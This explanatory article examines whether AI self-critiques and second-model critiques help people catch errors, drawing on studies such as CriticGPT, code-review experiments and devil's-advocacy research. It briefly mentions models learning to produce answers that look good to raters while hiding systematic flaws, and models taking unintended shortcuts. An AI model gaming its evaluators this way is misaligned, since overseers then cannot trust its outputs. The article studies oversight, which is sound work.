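# Model self-critique and human oversight: when counterarguments help people catch errors and when they become ritual

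## What model self-critique is and how its effect on a checker is measured

Model self-critique is an AI model's criticism of its own answer. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can summarise a document, solve an equation or write code and then, if asked, describe what may be wrong with the result. If a different model writes the criticism, it is a second-model critique. Either way, a person often has to accept or reject the answer. This person, the checker, might be a programmer merging code, a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis or a paid rater scoring replies.

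The critique may help the checker catch errors, as developers hope, but it may also be so vague that nobody acts on it, or make a wrong answer look as though someone had already checked it. Only experiments can show which of these happens, and their results are easy to misread because a checker's overall score can rise even as the checker misses more errors.

### Two answers and their critiques

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with a model's answer. One four-option problem asked for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, and DeepSeek R1 chose π²/4 − 2. Some participants also read reasons for and against that answer, written by a related model, DeepSeek V3. The reasons against were roughly that the solver might have misapplied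 a symmetry rule, that writing −1 instead of 1 in one step would change the answer to π²/4 + 2, another of the options, and that the exponential in the denominator might have caused a miscalculation.

The participants knew enough mathematics to follow the list of possible errors, but most didn't know enough to solve the problem. A solver could go wrong at each point listed, but the list gave no evidence that this solver had, and the answer was right.

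*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an early OpenAI study of critiques as an aid to human judgement, includes an example based on a story about a quiet, hard-working king. The story ends with the words "Minecraft Steve". When asked to summarise the setting, the model described a medieval kingdom. The critique said the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. A checker can verify the critique in seconds by rereading the last line.

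Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model both to answer and to criticise, so this was self-critique in the strict sense. They forced the model to write a critique even when the answer was perfect, so a reader could not infer from the presence of a critique that the answer was flawed. To estimate whether an answer had flaws, they used a separate critiqueability score, calculated by asking the model whether the answer had flaws and dividing the probability it gave to "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

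### Three uses of critique

Developers put critiques to three different uses, and people often discuss them as if they were one.

A model can use the critique to revise the answer before anyone sees it. Microsoft sells a version of this in Researcher, the report-writing agent in its Copilot assistant. A Microsoft employee posting as gauravanand (2026) announced the mode, called Critique, in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* on March 30, 2026. One model plans the task, searches and writes a draft. A second model then reviews the draft for source quality, completeness and citations, and produces an improved report. According to Microsoft's help page, GPT writes the draft and Claude reviews and improves it, so this is a second-model critique.

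The reader gets the finished report, and Microsoft describes no step at which the reader sees the reviewer's objections. If the reviewer doubted a claim and then let it stand, the reader has no way of knowing. The review may well improve the report. On a benchmark of 100 research tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, factual accuracy was 2.58 points higher than in the single-model version, but the benchmark measured the quality of the reports, not how well readers check them. A companion mode called Council comes closer to informing the reader by putting two models' reports side by side with a note on where they differ.

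Another use is to show the critique beside the answer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automatic code reviewer, which attaches comments to proposed changes to shared code. The same underlying model writes code in OpenAI's Codex and reviews it, so the comments are self-critique when Codex wrote the change. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to alter the code. In a newer kind of self-critique, the model assesses its own conduct. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) presents a way to train models to report that they broke instructions or took an unintended shortcut, even when the final output looks correct.

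The remaining use is to help the raters whose verdicts train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that would score well. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT, a critic for such raters. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its solution checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get round the check by giving another folder a similar name, and suggested a safer function.

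Overlooking that bug is worse for a rater than for a programmer, who lets only one bad function through, because the rater's mistake teaches the model that answers of this kind earn high marks. Saunders and colleagues worried that a model would learn in this way to give answers that look good to the evaluator but have systematic flaws.

Only the critique beside the answer and the critique for the rater bear directly on human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its risks call for it. One aim of oversight is to detect errors, which depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can spot them and whether the overseer can do anything about them. A critique could make errors more detectable if it appears on the screen, but not if a second model has already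 worked it into the text. They also warn that badly designed oversight creates an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

### Four measures

A checker's verdict on a single answer has four possible outcomes.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Correct acceptance | False alarm |
| Answer is wrong | Over-reliance | Catch |

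The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer from the model, so a checker with a catch rate of 40% over-relies on the other 60% of wrong answers. A false alarm is either a sound answer that the checker rejects or a flaw that a critique reports but that isn't there, such as the bugs that CriticGPT sometimes hallucinated. An invented bug can lead a checker to reject good code.

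Misplaced trust, which Palod and colleagues call false trust, is the share of a checker's accepted answers that are wrong. If a hospital acts on every answer its doctors approve, this measures how often the answers used in patient care are wrong. Palod and colleagues point out that a checker can keep misplaced trust low by rejecting almost everything.

Researchers use "hit" and "false alarm" in opposite ways, so the terms need definitions. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study with language models as the overseers, a "hit" is an error correctly rejected and a "false alarm" is a sound recommendation wrongly rejected. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" is accepting correct advice and a "false alarm" is accepting incorrect advice, which would be a missed error in *Beyond Accuracy*.

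Questionnaires about trust can't replace any of these measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the right answers. They similarly criticize the accuracy of final decisions as a measure, which 16 of the 22 experiments reported. Thirteen reported over-reliance, and only eight reported its opposite, the rejection of correct advice. A checker who catches an error may have held the right view before seeing anything from the model, so most of the experiments asked people for their own decision first and then let them revise it.

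### A worked example

In an invented example of how accuracy can mislead, a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Without help, a checker accepts 85% of the right answers and rejects 40% of the wrong ones. With a critique beside each answer, the same checker accepts 92% of the right answers and rejects 25% of the wrong ones.

| | Unaided | With critique |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 68 | 73.6 |
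| Right answers rejected (false alarms) | 12 | 6.4 |
| Wrong answers rejected (catches) | 8 | 5 |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 12 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts out of 100 | 76 | 78.6 |
| Misplaced trust | 12 of 80, or 15% | 15 of 88.6, or 16.9% |

The checker now catches five errors instead of eight, yet accuracy has risen by 2.6 points. The gain comes entirely from verdicts on the right answers, which outnumber the wrong ones four to one. An experimenter who reported only accuracy would call the critique a success. A checker who accepted every answer without reading it would get 80 verdicts right, more than in either column, without catching any errors.

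If half the answers were wrong, the result would reverse, because the same percentages would give 62.5 correct verdicts without the critique and 58.5 with it. Palod and colleagues used half right and half wrong answers because, when a model is nearly perfect, people who trust every answer do well whatever explanation they read.

In the original mix, the critique prevents 5.6 false alarms but lets through three more errors, so it is worth using only if accepting a wrong answer does less than about 1.9 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true for a restaurant recommendation, but it plainly isn't for a drug dose.

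Signal detection theory gives a way to see what has happened to the checker. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed looking at oversight in these terms, with the inaccurate or unfair output as the signal that a person must pick out. The theory separates two things. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. The criterion, written c, is how much it takes before the checker rejects anything. With z as the function that turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve:

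d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The checker's d′ falls from 0.78 unaided to 0.73 with the critique, while c rises from 0.64 to 1.04. So with the critique, the checker is no better at telling wrong answers from right ones, and if anything slightly worse, but is much more willing to accept answers.

Raters' overall accuracy can be higher with a model's help even when their accuracy is lower on the items the model gets wrong, where human checking is most needed. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive replies. In one condition, a model split each task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers for the rater to edit. Overall accuracy, by majority of three raters, was 62.5% without help and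 64.5% with it. On the items the model got wrong, accuracy was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with it. This help was not a critique, and Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison between conditions doesn't establish cause.

Help from an AI assistant can raise accuracy where the assistant is right without lowering it where the assistant is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, raters saw only the evidence that an assistant had found, without its verdict. Their accuracy was 79.3% where the assistant was right, compared with 71.3% unaided, and did not change where it was wrong.

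### Help, ritual and false reassurance

A critique helps when it raises the catch rate without causing too many false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* illustrates its measures with an overseer that rejects 99% of errors but also 58% of sound recommendations, which few organisations could work with. Trębacz and colleagues use a formula to weigh each reported bug: the chance that the report is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it, minus the chance that it is incorrect times the cost of a false alarm. They chose to miss some bugs so that they could make fewer spurious comments, because they reasoned that programmers stop using a noisy reviewer. The checker's reason for rejecting an answer also matters. *Beyond Accuracy* counts a "right-reason hit" only if the overseer names the rule that the answer broke, which excludes lucky catches by someone who is suspicious of everything.

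A critique is ritual when checkers who see it accept the same answers as checkers who don't. An unchanged average verdict doesn't quite prove this, because a critique could expose some errors and hide as many others. A careful comparison therefore looks at the verdicts on each answer.

False reassurance means that acceptance or confidence rises for wrong answers as well as right ones, as it did for the checker in the worked example. A critique that finds nothing can also cause it. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. Confidence is worth measuring separately even when verdicts don't change, because a checker who has become surer of a wrong answer is presumably less likely to ask a colleague.

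Researchers hold four positions on which outcome to expect. The first, held by Saunders and colleagues, is that pointing out flaws helps people find them, since verifying a flaw is easier than discovering one. The second, supported by much older research on human groups, is that opposition improves decisions even when someone is assigned to provide it, whether through devil's advocacy, which attacks a proposal, or dialectical inquiry, which sets a full counter-plan against it. The third is that assigned dissent becomes a ritual, which people hear out and then ignore. The fourth and most pessimistic is that stated objections make people trust an answer too much, because an answer that comes with its own criticism looks more honest and more thoroughly examined than it is.

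The disagreement depends largely on four questions that experiments can address: whether a model can find the flaws in its own answer, whether people judge better when they see both sides (in a single text or in a debate between two models), whether they check less when a machine helps them check, and whether requiring them to act on an objection makes a difference.

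## The case that pointing out flaws helps people find them

People usually have to search for a mistake, but they can confirm one that somebody has pointed out by looking in one place. Saunders and colleagues included a task that shows this clearly, the logic puzzle 3-SAT. The solver sets each of several letters to true or false so that every clause in a long list meets at least one of its three conditions. Without help, a person checking a proposed solution may have to go through the whole list. In one example, the critique pointed to a clause that required g to be false, f to be true, or a to be true. The solution had g true, f false and a false, so it was wrong. A person can confirm this by checking three values, however long the list is.

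A critic can help people find flaws without being cleverer than the author. Saunders and colleagues, whose model criticised its own answers, argue that a model can detect flaws it failed to avoid because recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. People often find the same when they proofread their own writing. The model does have to put at least some of the flaws it detects into words, which it doesn't always manage. It can also be wrong fairly often and still be useful, since a person who can confirm a real flaw can presumably dismiss an invented one, though this takes time.

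Saunders and colleagues also argue by analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much work they take. In the analogy, a person can do only a limited amount of work, while the model has no such limit.

- If people train the model by showing it answers, it learns only to solve problems that people can already solve (the class P).
- If people judge the model's answers instead, the model can learn problems whose solutions people can verify but might never have found (NP).
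- If a critic helps the judge, the judge can handle a harder kind of question: is there an answer A such that, for every critique C, C fails as an objection to A? The person never has to search for C, only to recognise a valid one.

The last step assumes a critic that finds a valid objection whenever one exists and a person who always recognises it. Neither exists, so the analogy shows only how far critiques could, in principle, extend what a person can judge. Saunders and colleagues concede that for some tasks the analogy fails even in principle. For example, an objection to a plan for solving climate change may depend on an economic question that is as hard to judge as the plan.

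### The 2022 experiment

OpenAI asked labelers to list every flaw they could think of in summaries that each covered one aspect of a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Labelers had no time limit and were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. Some started with an empty form, while others saw up to eight critiques from OpenAI's best model, sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was. Labelers who saw critiques could copy them into their own lists and edit them.

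The summaries came from three sources: the model that wrote the critiques, a person summarizing honestly, and the same person deliberately hiding a flaw that would be hard to spot. The critiques were self-critique only when the model had also written the summary. The hidden flaws mattered most to the experiment because the person who planted each one knew the right answer. That person wrote the flaw down, and later judged whether the labelers had found it and whether their other complaints were valid.

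Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them, each give or take about five points. The flaws they listed were about as likely to be valid with critiques (71%) as without (73%). But they listed more flaws with critiques, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from roughly 0.2 to 0.4. For summaries written by the model, labelers reported at least one flaw in 78% of them with critiques and 54% without, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 with critiques and 5.6 without.

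Most of the flaws on the assisted lists came straight from the model, and labelers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. They may have checked the critiques and agreed with them, or accepted them without much thought. The share of valid flaws held steady, which is some evidence against careless acceptance, but telling the two apart would require knowing how many of the critiques offered were valid.

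In an earlier trial, labelers found 0.74 flaws per summary unaided, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case. In the main experiment, the number of minor flaws they found increased most, but they also found more major and critical ones.

### Why a list of flaws isn't a verdict

A correct critique may not help a person judge whether a summary is accurate. In one of the random samples of model critiques that Saunders and colleagues published, the model had summarised why Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, wanted a more limited view of human rights, and had written "principals" where it meant "principles". All five of its critiques were about that word, and two of them proposed adding a letter. The other three were correct, and a person marked them as helpful. A labeler who copied one of those three would have found a flaw, but that flaw would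 not help them decide whether the summary got Pompeo's reasons right.

To reach a verdict, a checker must decide whether any listed flaw matters and, if none does, whether something unlisted is wrong. Labelers in the 2022 experiment provided lists and ratings, and there was no independent record of which model-written summaries were bad. The rise from 54% to 78% therefore can't be divided into catches and false alarms. Some of it may be a shift in what signal detection theory calls the criterion, because people who have just read eight complaints may be more willing to call anything flawed. The result on planted flaws is much harder to explain that way, since labelers had to name the particular flaw someone had hidden.

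OpenAI had first tried a task closer to a verdict, in which labelers compared answers. Critiques written by people made a single labeler significantly more accurate, measured against the combined judgement of five unaided people. Critiques written by the model produced an improvement small enough to be noise. The comparisons needed much more labeling to show any effect, so the team dropped them. I think this result supports the principle that pointing out flaws helps people find them, but counts against the 2022 model, whose critiques people also rated as substantially less helpful than human ones.

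In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues tested whether critiques lead to better final answers. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. When people wrote all the answers and critiques, accuracy on a maths test was 66.3% for those answering alone, 82.5% for those who saw two other people's answers, and 90.6% for those who also saw two critiques of those answers. A majority vote among five people answering separately, which took about the same total effort, reached 81.8%.

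Critiques helped people less when the same model wrote both the answers and the critiques. The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The table shows the percentage of questions that people answered correctly.

| Test and model | Alone | With two model answers | With critiques as well | With critiques of the critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
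| Maths, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. The self-critiques added 1.6 to 7.8 percentage points, or one to five questions out of 64. A further layer of criticism made people less accurate in all three cases. With so few questions, the smallest of these differences could easily be due to chance.

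### OpenAI's code critic

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of code. People who rate a critique may not know whether the bug it describes is real, or whether the critique has missed a worse one, so the researchers had contractors plant the bugs. Each contractor inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then explained it as if they had caught it in a review. The contractor also ran an existing critic on the code to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

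The same contractor, who knew where the bug was, then rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people will rate a critique, and then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same GPT-4-family model and then had different training, so this is second-model critique between two very closely related models.

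A critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, and also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues added a search step to control this trade-off. The software forces CriticGPT to quote a piece of the code and comment on it, and generates four versions. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes CriticGPT extend each with another quotation and comment, and carries on for four rounds. From the resulting 28 critiques it picks the one with the highest value of:

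reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

A higher length modifier favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for raters whose judgments are used to train a model.

Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with errors ChatGPT had made by itself, and in over 80% on code with inserted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each piece of code, but they made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

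Some contractors worked with a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own. These teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone and were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT, with fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than CriticGPT alone. The model did most of the searching, and people removed claims that failed when they looked at the code, as we would expect if pointing out flaws helps people find them. They missed some of these claims, since the teams still reported more invented bugs and petty complaints than people working alone.

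McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques rated them that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers, because CriticGPT had also selected the answers in the first group, and answers it selects are more likely to be bad whether or not the reviewer reads the critique.

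Like the 2022 experiment, this work mostly measured the quality of lists. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data, but say they did not test this assumption. The code was also short, whereas a bug in real software can span many lines or several files.

### What happens in code review

Programmers have since become the largest group of people who regularly read a model's criticism. The best controlled test of whether it helps them is still *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers started a third of the reviews from scratch, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers had compiled themselves but presented as automatically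 generated.

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems, 11.8 on average compared with 7.7, and kept 89% of the ones it had raised. But they found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as developers without help. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had searched as hard as usual and added GPT-4's list to their own, they should have found around 70%, assuming the two lists overlapped only by chance. Instead, they mostly stayed with the lines GPT-4 had commented on.

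The extra problems also tended to be less serious. Two outside developers rated the severity of the planted problems at 2.2 out of 3 and that of GPT-4's extra ones at 1.6. In one serious bug that GPT-4 missed, a function for hexadecimal (base 16) numbers converted to base 8.

Developers who received the complete list usually reported every planted problem. That fits the claim that people can confirm a flaw once they see it, but developers who trusted the list blindly would have done the same. The list didn't save developers time, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the developer has finished a first pass. GPT-4 is far behind current reviewers, which can search a whole codebase and run the code, so a repeat today would probably start from a better list. *(When) Should a Software Factory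 be Lights-off?* (October 2026), a benchmark of such reviewers, still cites the experiment as a warning against trusting automatic reviews too much.

Evidence from everyday use is much larger in scale, but it lacks planted bugs. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI restate the original argument in terms of computation, arguing that a few well-aimed checks are often enough to show that a code change is wrong, whereas writing a correct one takes a broad search. Their reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computation that had gone into writing the code, though reducing that computation hurt its performance more on model-written code than on human-written code. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer accepted changes that later needed a bug fix, which is closer to the outcome that matters,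 but they give no figure and had no comparison group.

Open-source developers adopt far fewer suggestions. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of the code suggested by human reviewers. For suggestions about defects, the rates were 16.7% and 53.7%. Of the conversations that AI reviewers started, 85% to 87% ended after the first comment.

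It would be a mistake to treat 16.6% as a catch rate. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had turned down:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was incorrect or would break the code | 28.7% |
| The developer fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| The change was unnecessary or already handled | 16.4% |
| The developer reported a fix, but no matching change appeared | 11.2% |
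| The developer preferred a different approach | 10.2% |

In the first case the developer was right to refuse, and in the second the critique may have worked. OpenAI's 52.7% counts any change that addressed a comment, and OpenAI had tuned its reviewer to comment only when its confidence was fairly high, so the two figures are less contradictory than they look. Results from other deployments differ just as much. According to *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), programmers at Google resolved 40% of the comments from one tool, while another study found that programmers resolved 73.8% of automated comments but took longer to finish each change.

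The GitHub data include a small amount of self-critique. In 928 conversations, an AI agent reviewed code that an agent had written, and in 94% of these it was the same agent. The reviewing agent's first comment led directly to a related change in 30.9% of cases, compared with 24.5% when agents reviewed human-written code. There is no sign here that developers dismiss self-critique, although these conversations are a very small part of the collection and may come from unusual projects.

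*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of programmers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid, and 57% said they use the comments to understand the change. A survey can't show how thoroughly they check.

In academic peer review, people could find AI criticism valuable and still not change their verdict. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added one labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. The papers were human work, so the reviews were not critiques of a model's answers. Of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded to a survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have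 caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper, though some may already have reached the right view, and the survey was voluntary.

### Rating a model's answers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a recent Google DeepMind fact-checking study, raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. They were right 75.1% of the time on average, while an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. It's hard for people to add anything when the assistant is that much more accurate than they are.

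The researchers therefore gave people only the 280 sentences on which the AI rater was least confident. On those sentences, a majority vote of unaided people was more accurate than the AI rater, which was right only 60.5% of the time. Dividing the work this way brought accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, and showing people the search results and quotations the AI had found raised it to 91.3%.

The argument for critiques also applies to quotations, because a rater can compare a sentence with a quotation much faster than they can find the quotation. Raters relied too much on the AI when the screen also displayed its explanation, verdict and confidence. The benefit of the quotations faded as raters gained practice, and by then the forms of help that pushed raters towards an answer were making them less accurate.

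## The case that assigned opposition improves decisions

A list of flaws helps a checker only if some of the flaws are real. Since the late 1960s, management researchers have made the bolder claim that opposition can improve a decision even when the opponent is playing a role and doesn't believe the objections. They tested this with devil's advocacy, in which the opponent only attacks the plan, and dialectical inquiry, in which the opponent offers a rival plan.

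Most of the people in these experiments were students planning strategy for imaginary companies. But some worked alone with an expert's written recommendation and a written attack on it, which is close to what a checker sees when a critique appears beside a model's answer.

### Where the methods came from

Richard Mason proposed dialectical inquiry in his 1969 paper *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*. He thought a planning method should expose the assumptions under a plan, so that managers could reconsider them, and should also suggest better assumptions. Existing methods often did neither. Mason modeled dialectical inquiry on Hegel's philosophy, in which a thesis meets its antithesis and their conflict produces a synthesis.

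Mason tried the method in a company whose top executives had split into two camps with almost opposite views of how the business worked. Simko (1992) retells the story in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*. With a deadline close, neither camp had time to test its assumptions. Mason presented both cases to the executives, then showed that each of the company's ordinary operating figures, such as profit and return on investment, could support either plan. The executives, who had thought they were arguing about the figures, then set about writing a new plan.

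The story includes no comparison with a company that tried something else. Chanin, Wulwick and Shapiro (1984), in *A Study of Comparative Effectiveness of Problem-Solving Technologies*, point out that the early field studies had no comparison groups, reported no statistics and measured success by the opinions of the participants or the researchers.

Devil's advocacy is named after the official who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. The psychologist Irving Janis popularized it in the 1970s as a remedy for groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. He advised leaders to keep their own preferences quiet at first, bring in outside experts to challenge the group, and appoint one or more devil's advocates. *Alive and well after 25 years*, a review of groupthink research, cites an earlier review in which most studies only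 partly supported the theory. Devil's advocacy could still work even if the theory were wrong, so it needs to be tested separately.

Richard Cosier, a management researcher, ran many of those tests starting in the late 1970s. He agreed with Mason that conflict was useful but doubted that a counter-plan was the best way to create it. He wanted controlled experiments before anyone recommended the method to managers.

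### Both procedures on one case

Simko mentions a company that keeps losing market share. Management wants to restructure it to cut operating costs, which would be a mistake if the real problem were an unhappy sales force. The further details below are invented to show how each procedure would handle the case.

Devil's advocacy would go like this:

1. The planners write up the restructuring plan and their reasons for it.
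2. They present it to the people who will decide.
3. A critic examines it for "inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies", as teaching material from the Open University puts it. The critic asks how the planners know that customers are leaving over price, and why the company lost most ground in the region where its prices were lowest. The critic doesn't have to suggest anything else.
4. The decision makers accept the plan, change it or start again.

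Dialectical inquiry needs more work from the opposition:

1. The planners list what the plan takes for granted: customers leave because of price, lower costs would allow lower prices, and the sales staff are doing their jobs well.
2. Another group reverses those assumptions and writes the best plan it can from the same sales figures. It would keep the present structure, raise commissions and retrain the sales staff, on the assumption that customers leave because nobody calls them back.
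3. The two sides present their plans and debate them, concentrating on the assumptions.
4. The decision makers agree on which assumptions they accept and write a final plan from those. It may resemble neither of the first two.

Chanin and Shapiro (1982), in *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies*, ran a timed version of dialectical inquiry. Each team had a president and three vice presidents, and the vice presidents wrote three conflicting plans from the same data. Each vice president had three or four minutes to present a plan, and the team discussed it for about as long. The team then had up to six minutes to agree on assumptions and up to 45 to make its final decision.

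*Assumptional Analysis*, a later paper by Mason's collaborators, set out a more systematic procedure for uncovering a plan's assumptions, working out their effect and challenging them. In some versions, participants also rated each assumption's importance and certainty, which presumably kept them from debating assumptions that were doubtful but unimportant.

### Why an objector need not believe the objection

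People who write a plan have trouble seeing its assumptions because they take them for facts about the business. More data may not help. In Mason's company the figures fitted both plans, so the executives could have kept collecting figures without settling anything. An opponent can get the assumptions stated aloud, so that people can ask whether they're true.

A critic's objection can be useful whatever the reason for raising it. If a critic asks how the planners know that customers are leaving over price, and the planners don't know, the plan has a gap even if the critic privately likes it. The question is useful even if customers are leaving over price, because the company is better off checking before it restructures.

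Assigning a critic instead of waiting for a volunteer also ensures that even a popular plan gets challenged, and colleagues have less reason to resent someone who is doing a job. Unassigned disagreement doesn't seem to have helped companies. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, a meta-analysis of top management teams, concludes that firms have not yet benefited from their leaders' differing views. A formal procedure might do better, but the meta-analysis doesn't show that it would.

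Simko came fairly close to testing whether it matters that people believe what they argue. In a variation on dialectical inquiry called dialectical exchange, two subgroups wrote plans, swapped them, and each argued for the plan the other had written. Undergraduates, MBA students and managers tried the methods in a computerised business game. Teams using ordinary dialectical inquiry or the exchange did better than teams that worked towards consensus. There was little significant difference in performance between the two kinds of debate, but people in the exchange reported less conflict.

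So people could argue for a plan they hadn't written without doing the team much harm. But each plan had authors in the room who believed in it, and an objection written to order doesn't. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared assigned critics with people who truly disagreed, and her results are much less encouraging.

Developers can tell a language model to critique any answer. If assigned opposition works by exposing assumptions, they don't have to settle the hard question of whether the model "believes" what it writes.

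### A reader, a report and a critique

Cosier and Charles Schwenk, another management researcher, usually simplified the procedures for the laboratory. Each participant received an expert's plan alone, with a critique, or with a counter-plan, and then made a decision without any meeting or debate.

Schwenk's 1984 experiment, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, used all three versions. Participants read a case about a company, came up with alternative strategies and made a final recommendation. The material from the expert and the opposition came on paper or on video, and a control group got no help, which made seven conditions.

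When the material was presented on paper, participants who received the critique came up with more strategic alternatives than those who received the expert report alone or with a counter-plan. The critique also reduced the influence of the expert report on people's final recommendations, but the counter-plan did not. People who received either the critique or the counter-plan were more satisfied with the process than people who received only the report.

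However, participants with the written critique suggested fewer alternatives for functional areas (departments such as marketing or production) than people who had no help. So did participants who watched the expert report or the counter-plan on video. A critique of somebody else's plan may have drawn attention to the large questions the plan raised and away from smaller ones it left out.

In an earlier experiment that Simko describes, Cosier and Schwenk asked 96 business undergraduates to predict companies' price/earnings ratios (share price divided by earnings per share) from three other financial ratios. They later suggested why a critique might do more than a full alternative. In their view, a plan and a counter-plan push the reader to choose one of the two, while a critique offers no ready-made replacement and so gives the reader more reason to go back to the data.

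Schwenk repeated the task in 1982 and added a condition with both a critique and a counter-plan. The critique seems to have been the useful part, since people who received it, with or without the counter-plan, did better than those who received the expert's plan alone or with only a counter-plan.

Of the work on human decision making, this is the closest to an AI answer with a critique attached. The participant has a finished recommendation from a source expected to know more, along with a written objection to it. The participant can't ask questions and decides alone. The objection is presented as written by someone other than the expert, so the setting resembles critique by a second model more than self-critique.

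Schwenk's experiment differs from OpenAI's 2022 study in what the researchers measured. A company case has no answer key, so nobody could say whether the expert report in Schwenk's experiment was wrong. Participants were right to rely on it less if it was bad, but if it was good, the critique had in effect raised a false alarm. The critique may only have made participants more willing to doubt any report, without helping them tell good ones from bad, and counting the alternatives can't settle whether it did. OpenAI's labelers, by contrast, had to find a particular flaw that someone had hidden.

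### When there was a right answer

Some of Cosier's experiments used an objective score, which makes them more relevant to checking for errors. In one experiment that Simko describes, 84 MBA students made a series of predictions with advice that either conflicted or mostly agreed. They considered the conflicting advice more helpful, but it made no significant difference to their accuracy. Asking them only whether they liked having both views would have led to the wrong conclusion about whether the advice improved their predictions.

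In another experiment, 108 business undergraduates managed a simulated shop that sold two products. They decided on price, product mix, advertising and promotion in eight rounds. After the second round, some received an expert's plan alone, some the plan with a critique, some the plan with a counter-plan, and some nothing. The researchers had set up three different markets without telling the students. In all three, students with the critique made more profit than students given the plan alone or with a counter-plan. They also did better than students without help in two of the three.

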